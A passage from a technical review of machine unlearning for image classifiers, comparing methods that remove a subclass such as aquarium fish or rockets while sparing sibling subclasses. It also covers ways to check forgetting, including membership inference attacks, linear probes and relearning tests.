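Munba and GDR both try to find updates that serve forgetting and retention at once. Munba solves a bargaining problem between the two aims, and GDR adjusts conflicting gradients. On the siblings, DELETE is 67 points worse than Munba and 75 points worse than Cheng and colleagues' own method, although in the last column it is better than Munba and only two points worse than Cheng and colleagues' method.

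Some methods barely separated the subclass from its siblings. After SSD, the model still gave the right label to 37.4% of the removed training images and 43.8% of the siblings' training images. After gradient ascent, the figures were 70.5% and 72.8%. Both methods weakened the label "fish" more than they weakened anything specific to aquarium fish.

### Why DELETE spares other classes but not siblings

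DELETE trains the model on the forget set alone, using target probabilities that come from the original model. If the original model gives an image the scores $z_i$ and the image's label is $u$, the target is

$$p_u=0,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq u}e^{z_j}}\quad\text{for } i\neq u.$$

Suppose the original model gives an aquarium fish a probability of 0.90 for "fish", 0.06 for "aquatic mammals", 0.03 for "reptiles" and 0.01 for "flowers". DELETE sets the first to zero and scales up the others to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

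Training minimises the KL divergence from this target to the model's output $q$, which Zhou splits into a forgetting part and a retention part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(b)}\,\|\,q^{(b)}\big)+(1-p_u)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q).$$

Here $p^{(b)}$ contains two numbers, the probability of the old label and the probability of all other labels combined, while $\hat p$ contains the relative probabilities of those other labels. The retention part matters because accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes fell from 95.0% to 76.9% when Zhou flattened the relative probabilities, and to 18.8% with stronger flattening.

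DELETE works very well for removing whole classes. After it removed one CIFAR-10 class, the model's accuracy was 0% on that class and 95.0% on the other test images, where a retrained model scored 95.2%. DELETE used no retained images, which is useful to an owner who no longer has them.

In subclass unlearning, however, the siblings share the label that DELETE sets to zero. The retention part preserves every label except "fish", and the training data contains no sharks or trout to keep the "fish" score up. The target of zero is also wrong. Zhou chose it because retrained models give a removed class a probability close to zero, but they do so only when the whole class has been removed.

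Zhou also tested a milder target, in which the old label keeps part of its original probability. Accuracy on test images of the removed CIFAR-10 class was 37.3% when the label kept a quarter of its probability and 76.8% when it kept half. An owner who had estimated the right forget accuracy could adjust this fraction to aim for it. The training data would probably still need to include images of the sibling subclasses.

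### Raising the loss on the removed subclass

Cheng and colleagues use two stages. The first makes the model forget aquarium fish without harming other superclasses, and the second repairs the siblings.

The first stage raises the average loss on the forget set, $L_f$, on the condition that the average loss on the other superclasses, $L_{\mathrm{rem}}$, stays at its original value. A common way to enforce such a condition is to add a penalty of fixed size, but the owner then has to guess the size. Cheng and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty during training. Writing $e=L_{\mathrm{rem}}(\theta)-L_{\mathrm{rem}}(\theta_o)$ for the excess loss on the other superclasses, they minimise

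$$-L_f(\theta)+\lambda e+\frac{\mu}{2}e^2$$

and repeat two steps:

1. Change the weights a little to lower this sum.
2. Replace $\lambda$ by $\lambda+\mu e$.

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\mu$ is 10. If the first update raises the loss on the other superclasses by 0.05, $\lambda$ becomes 0.5. In the next update, that loss has a weight of $\lambda+\mu e=1.0$, up from zero in the first. The weight keeps growing until the excess disappears, and shrinks if the loss falls below its original value. To stop a few images from dominating, Cheng and colleagues also ignore any increase in an image's loss beyond 10.

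This stage leaves out the siblings because their gradients conflict with those of the forget set. One pass through the data makes the model forget the whole superclass. It then labels no aquarium fish or other fish correctly, while its accuracy on the other superclasses is 84.7%.

They also tried including the siblings in the condition from the start. Accuracy was then 5.0% on test images of aquarium fish, 72.8% on the siblings and 84.1% on the other superclasses. (The row labels in their table are reversed from their description, but only the description makes sense.) This simpler version comes within six points of the full method on the siblings and does three points better on the other superclasses, although they present it as evidence that the siblings should be left out of the condition.

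### Repairing the siblings

The second stage trains the model on the siblings, using the same kind of gradient projection as Vahedifar and colleagues. Here it protects the losses on the forget set and on the other superclasses. With $g_{\mathrm{adj}}$, $g_f$ and $g_{\mathrm{rem}}$ for the gradients of the three losses and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(g_{\mathrm{adj}}-\mathrm{Proj}_V\,g_{\mathrm{adj}}\big),\qquad V=\mathrm{span}\{g_f,\,g_{\mathrm{rem}}\}.$$

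The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_V\,g_{\mathrm{adj}}$ is the part of the siblings' gradient that lies in the span of the other two gradients. Subtracting it leaves a direction in which a small step lowers the siblings' loss in proportion to $\eta$ but changes the other two losses only in proportion to $\eta^2$.

When Cheng and colleagues ran this version, the average loss on aquarium fish stayed level, as intended, but accuracy on them rose steadily. Training on trout and sharks also lowers the loss on the aquarium fish that look most like trout and sharks. The projection then keeps the average constant by raising the loss on the other aquarium fish. One very high loss can offset several low ones, so these changes don't show up in the average.

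The table illustrates the effect with five made-up images. It lists their losses from lowest to highest, before and after a repair that keeps the average loss fixed.

| | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| After the repair | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Squared difference | 15.21 | 16.81 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9.00 | 10.70 |

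Before the repair, every loss is above $\log 20\approx3.0$, so the model labels none of the five images "fish". Afterwards, two images have losses of 0.1 and 0.4, which correspond to probabilities of 90% and 67% for "fish". Accuracy rises from 0% to 40%, while the average loss stays the same.

The bottom row provides the remedy. Its average is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two sets of losses. With both lists in order, it is

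$$W_2^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)^2,$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the $i$-th lowest losses before and after. It is 10.7 in the example, but would be at most 0.04 if no loss had moved by more than 0.2. Cheng and colleagues replace the forget loss in the projection with

$$\tilde L_f=(1-c)\,L_f+c\,W_2^2,$$

where $c=0.5$ and the losses at the end of the first stage serve as the "before" list. An update that would push some losses towards zero and others upwards now changes $\tilde L_f$, so the projection removes much of it.

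This is the basis of Cheng and colleagues' upper limit on forget accuracy. If every removed image has a loss of at least $m$ when the repair begins, each one that the model later labels correctly adds at least $(m-\log n)^2$ to the sum of squared differences, where $n$ is the number of superclasses. If $\tilde L_f$ stays exactly constant and $c=0.5$, $W_2$ cannot exceed 1, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f\le\frac{1}{(m-\log n)^2}.$$

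With 20 superclasses, $m=8$ limits accuracy to 4%, $m=5$ to 25%, and $m=4$ to a useless 99%. The guarantee depends on the lowest loss the first stage achieved and covers only the images in the forget set, not new photographs of aquarium fish.

In practice the penalty worked as Cheng and colleagues intended. It reduced the share of removed training images that the model labelled "fish" from 18.9% to zero, and the share of new aquarium fish images from 14.3% to 2.3%. It also lowered accuracy on the siblings from 87.0% to 78.2%.

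An owner who wants to match a retrained model should probably leave the penalty out. The retrained model scored 38.4% on the removed training images and 83.9% on the siblings, and the version without the penalty is closer on both. Some of the rise in forget accuracy during the repair reflects what a retrained model would also learn about fish from images of sharks and trout. The repair may also restore what the original model learned from the deleted images, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

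### How the method compares with retraining

Cheng and colleagues report retrained models only in an appendix, where they interpret the 38.4% as a sign that retraining does not always erase strongly. If the retrained model is the target, their result is about 38 points too low and fine-tuning's 76.7% is about 38 points too high. L1-sparse comes closest overall, within two points of the retrained model on the siblings and the other superclasses but 18 points too high on the removed images.

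Their method took 14.2 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 12.4 for fine-tuning and 70.1 for retraining.

The second test used Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes Cheng and colleagues grouped into 10 superclasses. They trained a Vision Transformer on these and removed dogs from "mammals". The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Dogs, training | Other mammals, test | Other superclasses, test |
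|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.5 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| Retrained model | 62.8 | 95.7 | 90.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.0 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.7 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| SCRUB | 8.1 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| SSD | 45.4 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| SalUn | 4.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 37.3 | 89.6 |

Their method again protects the siblings better than any other method that brings accuracy on the removed images near zero. DELETE again does well on other superclasses and badly on siblings, though less badly than with fish. SSD comes fairly close to the retrained model on dogs but loses 18 points on the other mammals.

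The amount of damage also depends on the network. On ResNet-18, SCRUB lowered accuracy on the other fish by 25 points. On a Vision Transformer given the same task, it lowered that accuracy by only about two points, from 91.8% to 89.6%, and left 1.9% accuracy on the removed training images. Cheng and colleagues' method scored 89.5% and 0.0% on the same two measures, so it had almost no advantage. For a large pretrained network, it makes sense to try the simpler method first and measure accuracy on the siblings before setting up two stages.

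### Deciding which images to protect

Once an owner has found all the aquarium fish, the siblings are the other images labeled "fish". But images with other labels may also be at risk. For example, rockets resemble skyscrapers, which belong to another superclass.

Cheng and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake in the list of siblings did little harm. They first moved a random fifth of the images from other superclasses, about 9,500, to the list. Accuracy on test images of aquarium fish rose from 2.3% to 5.3%, and accuracy on the siblings rose from 78.2% to 81.4%. When they instead left a fifth of the true siblings off the list, accuracy was 5.0% on aquarium fish and 77.3% on the siblings.

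They also built the list without using superclasses. For each image in the forget set, they found the 20 retained images with the most similar internal features. They counted how often each retained image appeared among these neighbours and protected the 10% with the highest counts. The results were similar to those with the superclass list. For rockets, this approach might add skyscrapers to the protected images. Because it relies on the original model's features, it is likely to miss an image that resembles the forget set in a way the model does not represent.

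Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) question whether every similar class deserves protection. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, they reply to Cheng and colleagues that a controlled spread of forgetting can be useful. They give the example of a person's face, which a model might partly reconstruct from similar-looking faces. They trained a model on 26 kinds of object in four visual styles, including sketches and photographs, and made it forget one kind in sketches only. When they added a term that pushes forgetting towards similar images, the model also forgot that kind in the other styles, and the effect carried over to the most similar class.

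Forgetting that spreads across styles suits an owner who wants to remove a concept completely but has only some of the images. Forgetting that spreads to sibling subclasses is harder to justify. A model retrained without aquarium fish recognises sharks as well as before, so making the altered model worse at recognising sharks brings it no closer to the retrained one. In the face example, the model would become worse at recognising people who look similar but made no request.

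### Forgetting, reminding and restoring in CLIP

The problem is harder with CLIP because the model's owner usually lacks its training data and has to preserve many abilities besides recognizing the siblings. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* proposes a three-stage method for removing marmosets from "monkey" and box turtles from "turtle". The method uses images of the removed subclass and of its siblings, which are the three other kinds of monkey or turtle in the experiment.

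In its forgetting step, the method divides each layer's importance to the marmosets by its importance to the sibling subclasses. It then reduces the similarity between marmoset images and the word "monkey" by training only the layers with the highest ratios. Unlike SSD's ratio, which divides by importance to all the training data, this one should make the training less likely to change features that all monkeys share.

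The reminding step trains the model again on the siblings to undo the damage. The sibling images may differ from CLIP's original training data, so the method first alters them slightly to bring the average and spread of their internal features close to the values that CLIP's normalisation layers stored during that training. It also keeps a running average of the weights so that no single update changes the model much.

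The restoring step sets the final weights to a weighted average of the altered and original weights. The owner tries several proportions and compares them on a small set of images.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the smaller of the two CLIP models in the marmoset test. ObjectNet is a separate collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Method | Marmosets | Other monkeys | All of ImageNet | ObjectNet |
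|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 68.9 |
| Three stages | 0.0 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuning on siblings | 2.5 | 87.1 | 25.6 | 19.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.2 | 22.1 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to recognise the sibling subclasses as well as marmosets. Fine-tuning on the siblings made the model much better at recognising the other monkeys, but it lost more than half its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. Sibling accuracy alone would have made that result look like a success, so overall accuracy is needed too.

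The three stages avoid both faults, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell by about 24 points. Removing box turtles from the same model left accuracy on the other turtles at 69.4%, down from 70.3%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by nine points.

The restoring stage could undo the forgetting if the owner optimises retained accuracy alone. Its formula selects the proportion that gives the highest accuracy on the comparison images, which need not include any from the forgotten subclass. In a test of removing aeroplanes from the larger CLIP model, accuracy on the retained classes kept rising as the share of the original weights grew. (The formula assigns the proportion to the altered weights, but the results fit only the reverse.) With 65% of the original weights, accuracy was 8.8% on aeroplanes and 63.2% on the retained classes. With 90%, these figures rose to 68.8% and 78.7%. The owner should therefore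 also set a limit on forget accuracy.

Too much reminding also does harm. Ten reminding steps gave 63.2% on the retained classes and 41.2% on ImageNet, while 100 steps gave 32.5% and 0.8%.

No one can easily retrain CLIP without marmosets, so the right forget accuracy is unknown. A CLIP model trained on other monkeys but not on marmosets would probably still match some marmosets to "monkey". A score of exactly zero on marmosets, next to 50% on other monkeys, suggests that the method lowers marmoset accuracy too much.

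### ERASE changes the image instead of the weights

*On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, published in September 2026, alters the image and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. Its method, ERASE, adds a fixed pattern that should make the classifier fail on rockets but still recognise tanks and tractors.

To build the pattern, ERASE first calculates how each pixel affects the loss. For a subclass $C$, it averages the signs of these slopes over the training images:

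$$P[C]=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

Adding a little of $P[\text{rocket}]$ to a rocket image tends to raise its loss, and subtracting a little of $P[\text{tank}]$ from a tank image tends to lower its loss. ERASE combines the two effects in one pattern,

$$v=\epsilon_f\,\delta_f-\epsilon_r\,\delta_r,$$

where $\delta_f$ is the rocket pattern and $\delta_r$ the average pattern of the siblings, both scaled to length one. Training adjusts only the two numbers $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_r$, using images of "vehicles 2". It raises the loss on rockets and lowers the loss on their siblings. If the two patterns are very similar, they largely cancel out and the method has little to work with.

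The classifier then handles each new image as follows:

1. Label the image as usual.
2. If the label is anything other than "vehicles 2", return it.
3. If the label is "vehicles 2", add the pattern, scaled to the image's overall brightness, and return the label that the classifier gives the altered image.

ERASE affects other superclasses so little because the check in the second step skips their images unless the classifier has already misclassified them as "vehicles 2".

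The paper calls the result functional forgetting because the rockets' influence stays in the weights. It still describes ERASE as a way to comply with regulation, but changing the input would not satisfy a law that requires the owner to remove the data's influence from the model itself. ERASE also has to store a new pattern calculated from the deleted rocket images, and the paper advises owners to treat these stored patterns as sensitive.

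Response times can also reveal the forgotten superclass, because only images that the classifier first labels "vehicles 2" go through it twice. The paper suggests running every image through twice, which removes the timing difference but doubles the computation.

ERASE is better suited to an owner who needs to suppress an output quickly, perhaps while a retrained model is in preparation.

### Results across many subclasses

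Cheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison mainly uses one subclass, which they picked because it comes first alphabetically. The ERASE paper averages over subclasses. It evidently uses all 100 in CIFAR-100, since the original model's average accuracy is the same for the forgotten subclass, the siblings and the rest. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with ± for the spread between subclasses.

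| Method | ResNet-18, forgotten | ResNet-18, siblings | ResNet-18, all retained | ViT, forgotten | ViT, siblings | ViT, all retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.8 ± 12.9 | 82.8 ± 9.1 | 82.8 | 90.0 ± 9.7 | 90.0 ± 5.8 | 90.0 |
| Ascent and descent | 25.8 ± 20.2 | 78.6 ± 8.8 | 81.2 | 24.5 ± 24.0 | 84.0 ± 7.5 | 85.5 |
| Teachers | 27.4 ± 22.7 | 77.4 ± 11.2 | 78.0 | 26.1 ± 26.0 | 80.9 ± 10.3 | 81.3 |
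| ERASE | 28.5 ± 17.8 | 76.0 ± 14.3 | 81.7 | 27.9 ± 18.9 | 81.1 ± 9.7 | 88.7 |
| DELETE | 18.4 ± 11.6 | 40.6 ± 14.7 | 77.7 | 1.2 ± 3.1 | 19.5 ± 21.0 | 52.0 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 9.9 ± 18.1 | 26.6 ± 21.7 | 60.7 | 9.9 ± 15.8 | 18.2 ± 21.4 | 34.4 |

"Ascent and descent" combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Boundary Unlearning moves the decision boundaries away from the forgotten images.

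The ERASE paper says its method offers the best balance between forgetting and retention. On CIFAR-100, that claim depends on the accuracy over all retained images, because the ascent-and-descent method forgets slightly more and keeps two to three points more accuracy on the siblings in both networks. ERASE has a clearer advantage on Tiny ImageNet, where its accuracy on all retained images is 82.8%, compared with 67.5% for ascent and descent, and its accuracy on the siblings is three points higher.

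DELETE's result for fish in Cheng and colleagues' test, 2.8% on the siblings, is unusually bad. Its average on the siblings in ResNet-18 is 40.6%. The two papers trained their models differently, which may explain part of the gap, but a single subclass is a poor basis for ranking methods. The average over all retained images again hides the damage. DELETE is level with the teacher method on that average, at 77.7%, but is 37 points worse on the siblings.

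The spread in forget accuracy is large for nearly every method. With the teachers on ResNet-18, scores of 5% and 50% would both be within one spread of the average. This is not necessarily a fault, because a method that imitated retraining perfectly would also show a wide spread. Foster and colleagues' retrained ResNet-18 scored between 10.5% and 91.5% on five subclasses. DELETE has a small spread on the Vision Transformer (1.2 ± 3.1) because it pushes almost every subclass close to zero, whatever a retrained model would score. The table includes no retrained models, so it cannot show which methods vary as retraining does.

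Sibling accuracy already varied by 9.1 points across superclasses in the original ResNet-18, because some superclasses are harder to recognise than others. After ascent and descent it varied by 8.8 points, which suggests that the loss of about four points was fairly even. After ERASE it varied by 14.3 points around an average of 76.0%, so the siblings in some superclasses probably lost far more accuracy than the average suggests.

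The sibling average can also hide damage. If accuracy on sharks fell from 80% to 20% while flatfish, rays and trout stayed at 80%, the average for the four would still be 65%. The tables in both papers report only that average for the siblings. An owner with fine labels should score each sibling separately, and one without them could label a few hundred test images from the affected superclass by hand.

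## Checking that the subclass is gone

After altering a classifier to forget rockets, the owner can check the model's predictions, confidence and internal features. Almost every check requires a comparison with the same measurement on a model retrained without rockets, because the right result is rarely zero.

### Accuracy on rockets and on everything else

The owner should measure forget accuracy twice, on the 500 deleted training images and on the 100 test images of rockets. A retrained model was trained on neither set, so its two scores should be about the same. If the altered model's scores clearly differ, it still responds differently to the deleted images than to new ones. A gap of up to about seven points could be chance. A score $p$ from $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which at 11% accuracy is 3.1 points for the test images and 1.4 for the training images.

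A model can reach the right accuracy without forgetting anything. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) includes in its comparison a method that blocks the output for the removed class and changes no weights. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the blocked model scored 0% on the removed class and 86.8% on the others, while the retrained model scored 0% and 86.0%. Lowering the final layer's bias for a class, a number the network adds to that class's score, has a similar effect. Several of the methods in the comparison drove this bias well below zero.

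These shortcuts are easier to catch after a subclass request. The model has no separate output for rockets, so lowering the bias for "vehicles 2" would also make it misclassify some tanks and tractors. Measuring test accuracy on each sibling subclass, and separately on the other 19 superclasses, would reveal these errors. But if the features feeding the final layer still distinguish rockets from tanks, that layer could divert only rockets, and these tests would not detect it.

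### Where the rockets go

Two models can both label 11 of 100 rockets "vehicles 2" and disagree about the other 89. Suppose a retrained model puts 55 of those in "large man-made outdoor things" and 34 elsewhere. One altered model splits them 50 and 39, and another 5 and 84. (These counts are invented.) The total variation distance compares the shares $p_k$ and $q_k$ that two models give each label:

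$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|.$$

If we treat "elsewhere" as one label, the distance from the retrained model is 0.05 for the 50–39 split and 0.50 for the 5–84 split, although forget accuracy is identical.

Counts can match even when individual predictions don't, so it also helps to compare the two models' probabilities image by image. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *ESC* (2025), list several measures that earlier papers used for this, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

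$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\log 2$. The owner should first calculate it between two retrained models, since they will also disagree on some images of rockets. An altered model should differ from a retrained one by no more than the two retrained models differ from each other.

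### How a membership inference attack works

Models are usually more confident about images they trained on, and a membership inference attack exploits this. A common version has four steps:

1. Collect some images the model trained on and some it has never seen.
2. Run them all through the model and record a number for each, such as the model's confidence $c(x)$.
3. Fit a small classifier that guesses from this number whether the model trained on the image.
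4. Apply the small classifier to the deleted images and report the share it flags as training images.

With logistic regression, which Foster and colleagues use, the third step fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ in a formula such as

$$P(\text{trained on }x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,c(x)+b)}}.$$

*Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack of this kind and another that is trained directly to tell the deleted images from test images by their loss. If the model has forgotten the deleted images, the loss attack should be correct about half the time. If the request is to delete rockets, the test images must also be rockets. Otherwise the attack can succeed just because rockets have a higher loss than other images.

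### Membership scores for sea

The table shows the share of deleted sea images that Foster and colleagues' attack flagged as training images, in percent.

| Model | ResNet-18 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| Retrained | 52.1 | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 65.0 |
| UNSIR | 80.4 | 77.0 |
| SSD | 21.8 | 82.2 |
| Amnesiac | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Teachers | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The retrained ResNet-18 had never trained on a sea image, yet the attack flagged more than half of them. This is probably because training on plains and clouds led the model to label sea images "natural scenes" with confidence, which the attack treats as a sign of membership. Training on sibling subclasses helps the model much less with rockets, and the attack flags only 3.9% of them. For 100 random images from CIFAR-10, it flags 74.2%. No single percentage is right for every request, and Foster and colleagues define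 success as matching the retrained model.

It is tempting to read the teacher method's 0% as perfect privacy. What matters for an individual photograph, though, is whether the attack treats it differently from a new photograph of the same kind. A simple measure is

$$\text{advantage}=\text{share of deleted images flagged}-\text{share of new images flagged}.$$

If the attack flagged none of the deleted sea images but half of the new ones, the advantage would be −50 points. An attacker could then treat a low score as evidence that the owner had deleted a photograph. If the attack flagged no sea images, the individual photographs would be safe from it, but the model's unusually low confidence on sea images could still reveal the deletion, which is the Streisand effect. Foster and colleagues report only the share for deleted images, so their figures don't show which of these happened.

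When the owner runs the attack on new sea images, the advantage should be close to zero, which also provides a target without retraining. Passing this test is necessary for subclass unlearning but far from sufficient. An original model would pass if it recognised new rockets exactly as well as its training rockets, even though it had learned about rockets from the images the owner wants to remove.

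### What a failed attack proves

Sepahvand and colleagues give a definition of unlearning that covers every possible attack. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of models that unlearning produces and $\nu$ the distribution that retraining produces. The two are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-close if, for every set of outcomes $B$,

$$\mu(B)\le e^{\varepsilon}\nu(B)+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\nu(B)\le e^{\varepsilon}\mu(B)+\delta.$$

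Let $B$ be the set of models that a test flags as unlearned rather than retrained. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, a test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models can flag at most 6.5% of unlearned ones. Flagging 30% would refute the claim that unlearned and retrained models are this close, but flagging only 5% would leave the claim open, since a better test might flag more.

Attacks that use one confidence threshold for all images are weak, because some images are easy for any model and others are hard. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' LiRA attack, which other researchers have adapted to unlearning, corrects for this difference. The owner would unlearn rockets in several models, retrain several others without rockets, and compare the two groups' results on each rocket image. This generally takes a lot of computation but is practical on CIFAR-20, where retraining takes minutes.

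Sepahvand and colleagues also attack the features inside the network, using a nearest-neighbour classifier. An attacker can learn at least as much from these features as from the outputs, because the model calculates its outputs from them. The output attacks were largely ineffective after random deletion, with similar results for every model, including the retrained one, but they were more informative after class deletions. When the researchers deleted ten images of one class, models whose weights in the second-to-last layer were closer to the retrained model's were generally less exposed to the feature attacks.

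### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a network's features still identify the forgotten images. The tester freezes the network, takes the list of numbers $h(x)$ that it passes to its final layer, and trains a new linear classifier on them using labelled images. For rockets against everything else, the probe would be

$$P(\text{rocket}\mid x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot h(x)+b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Only $w$ and $b$ change during training.

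Lee and colleagues trained probes on the original class labels after removing a tenth of the classes. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, SalUn reduced ordinary accuracy on the removed training images to 0%, but the probe still classified 86.8% of them correctly. L1-sparse also reduced ordinary accuracy to 0%, and the probe classified 62.0% correctly.

Probes also do well on retrained models, so these numbers are weaker evidence of failed unlearning than they seem. The table gives probe accuracy on the removed classes, in percent, including a result from *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026).

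| Study | Network and data | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 41.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 83.1 | 54.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | ViT, Tiny ImageNet | 95.6 | 66.6 |
| *Erased, but Not Gone* | One removed class | 98.2 | 45.1 |

In ordinary use, a retrained model scores zero on a removed class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also finds that probes can recover the class from retrained models, and attributes this largely to transfer, meaning that features a network learns for some classes help distinguish others. Pretraining may also contribute, since Lee and colleagues started their ResNet-18 and ViT from pretrained weights even when retraining.

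In some networks, a probe can hardly detect unlearning. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, removed ten classes of Tiny ImageNet, one at a time, from a Swin-T, another kind of vision transformer. Probes on the models retrained without each class averaged 88.2% accuracy on the removed classes, while the original model's ordinary accuracy on them was 87.8%. A probe accuracy of 88% after unlearning therefore doesn't show that the class is still there, because a model retrained without it scores about the same.

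*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore compares the probe score with the retrained model's. By that standard, SalUn's 86.8% is about 46 points too high and L1-sparse's 62.0% about 21, so both methods retain more of the forgotten knowledge than retraining does. Lee and colleagues' own method removes the main directions in which the forgotten images' features vary, which lowers the probe score on CIFAR-10 to 8.5%, against 41.3% after retraining. They count this as a success because they want the knowledge to be unusable, whatever its source. But 8.5% is too low for an owner who wants a model that has never seen the images.

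### What a probe would prove about rockets

All these probe scores come from whole-class removal, and such scores are harder to interpret when only a subclass is removed. A probe may separate rockets from tanks in a retrained model because the two look different. The original model was trained to give rockets and tanks the same label, which may have brought their features closer together. Retraining without rockets removes that pressure, so a retrained model might separate them better than the original does. Successful unlearning would then produce a high probe score.

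Habbati and colleagues use a test that suits a subclass better. They replace the final layer with a new one and train it only on retained images. After a whole-class deletion, the new layer should never predict the forgotten class. After a rocket deletion, it still has an output for "vehicles 2" and will label some rockets that way. The share of rockets it labels "vehicles 2" should match what the same procedure gives on a retrained model, presumably close to that model's usual 11%. If an altered model labelled 2% of rockets "vehicles 2" with its old final layer and 60% with a new one, its features would still group rockets with the vehicles.

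Other checks need no new classifier. *DECAF* (2026) checks whether the forgotten images still form a tight cluster in the features after the model has stopped classifying them correctly. Rockets might form a cluster in a retrained model too, so this check also needs a retrained model as a reference. Hatami and colleagues expect some traces to remain in early layers, which detect simple features that many classes share, and treat class structure in the deep layers as the real sign of incomplete forgetting.

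### Relearning tests

If a model has only hidden a class, it may relearn it unusually easily. Dehghani and colleagues test this without any real images:

1. Generate random lists of numbers in place of image features and run them through the model's final layer.
2. Keep the ones that the layer assigns to a retained class with high confidence, with that class as their label.
3. Take the ones it assigns with low confidence and label them as the forgotten class.
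4. Train only the final layer on both sets, then measure accuracy on real test images.

They combine two quantities. $R_f$ is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and $R_r$ is one minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The relearning score is their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}.$$

The table shows average accuracy on the forgotten class, in percent, before and after this procedure on ResNet-18.

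| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 32.0 | 0.1 | 33.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 1.0 | 75.0 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 35.7 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 61.4 |
| Teachers | 1.1 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 97.1 |

Even the retrained model "relearns" a class it has never seen. On CIFAR-10, its relearning score averages about 0.49, compared with 0.95 for the teacher method. Dehghani and colleagues treat the excess over the retrained model, here 0.46, as the stronger evidence of leftover structure. SCRUB has almost no excess on CIFAR-10 but a large one on CIFAR-100, and SalUn shows the reverse, so passing on one dataset does not reliably predict passing on another. Dehghani and colleagues also caution that a failure to relearn does not prove complete erasure.

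This procedure doesn't carry over directly to rockets, because it revives an output that the model has stopped using, and "vehicles 2" is still in use. The owner could instead train the altered and retrained models on the same few rocket photographs, labelled "vehicles 2", and compare how fast their accuracy on test rockets rises. Another option is to train both models further on the siblings alone. Dehghani and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which further training on retained images alone brought back forgotten examples. If the altered model's rocket accuracy rises well above the retrained model's, the altered model had kept some information about rockets.

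### A scorecard for rockets

The table uses Foster and colleagues' results to compare each model with their retrained ResNet-18 on three measures. The retrained model scores 81.5% on the retained subclasses and 10.7% on rockets, and the membership attack flags 3.9% of the deleted images. The table gives each model's differences from these figures in percentage points, and the average size of the three differences.

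| Model | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | −0.1 | −4.3 | −3.9 | 2.7 |
| Amnesiac | −0.1 | −10.0 | +2.8 | 4.3 |
| SSD | +0.9 | −8.6 | +7.0 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuning | −9.1 | −1.0 | +14.8 | 8.3 |
| UNSIR | −0.4 | +48.5 | +29.7 | 26.2 |
| Original | +1.0 | +68.6 | +85.6 | 51.7 |

Fine-tuning comes closest to the retrained model on forget accuracy, amnesiac comes closest on the membership score, and the teacher method has the smallest average gap. The teacher and amnesiac methods are equally close to the retrained model on retained accuracy. Choosing by the highest retained accuracy would instead favor SSD, and choosing by the lowest forget accuracy would favor amnesiac. On the Vision Transformer, SSD has the smallest average gap at 6.5 points, compared with 7.8 for the teacher method.

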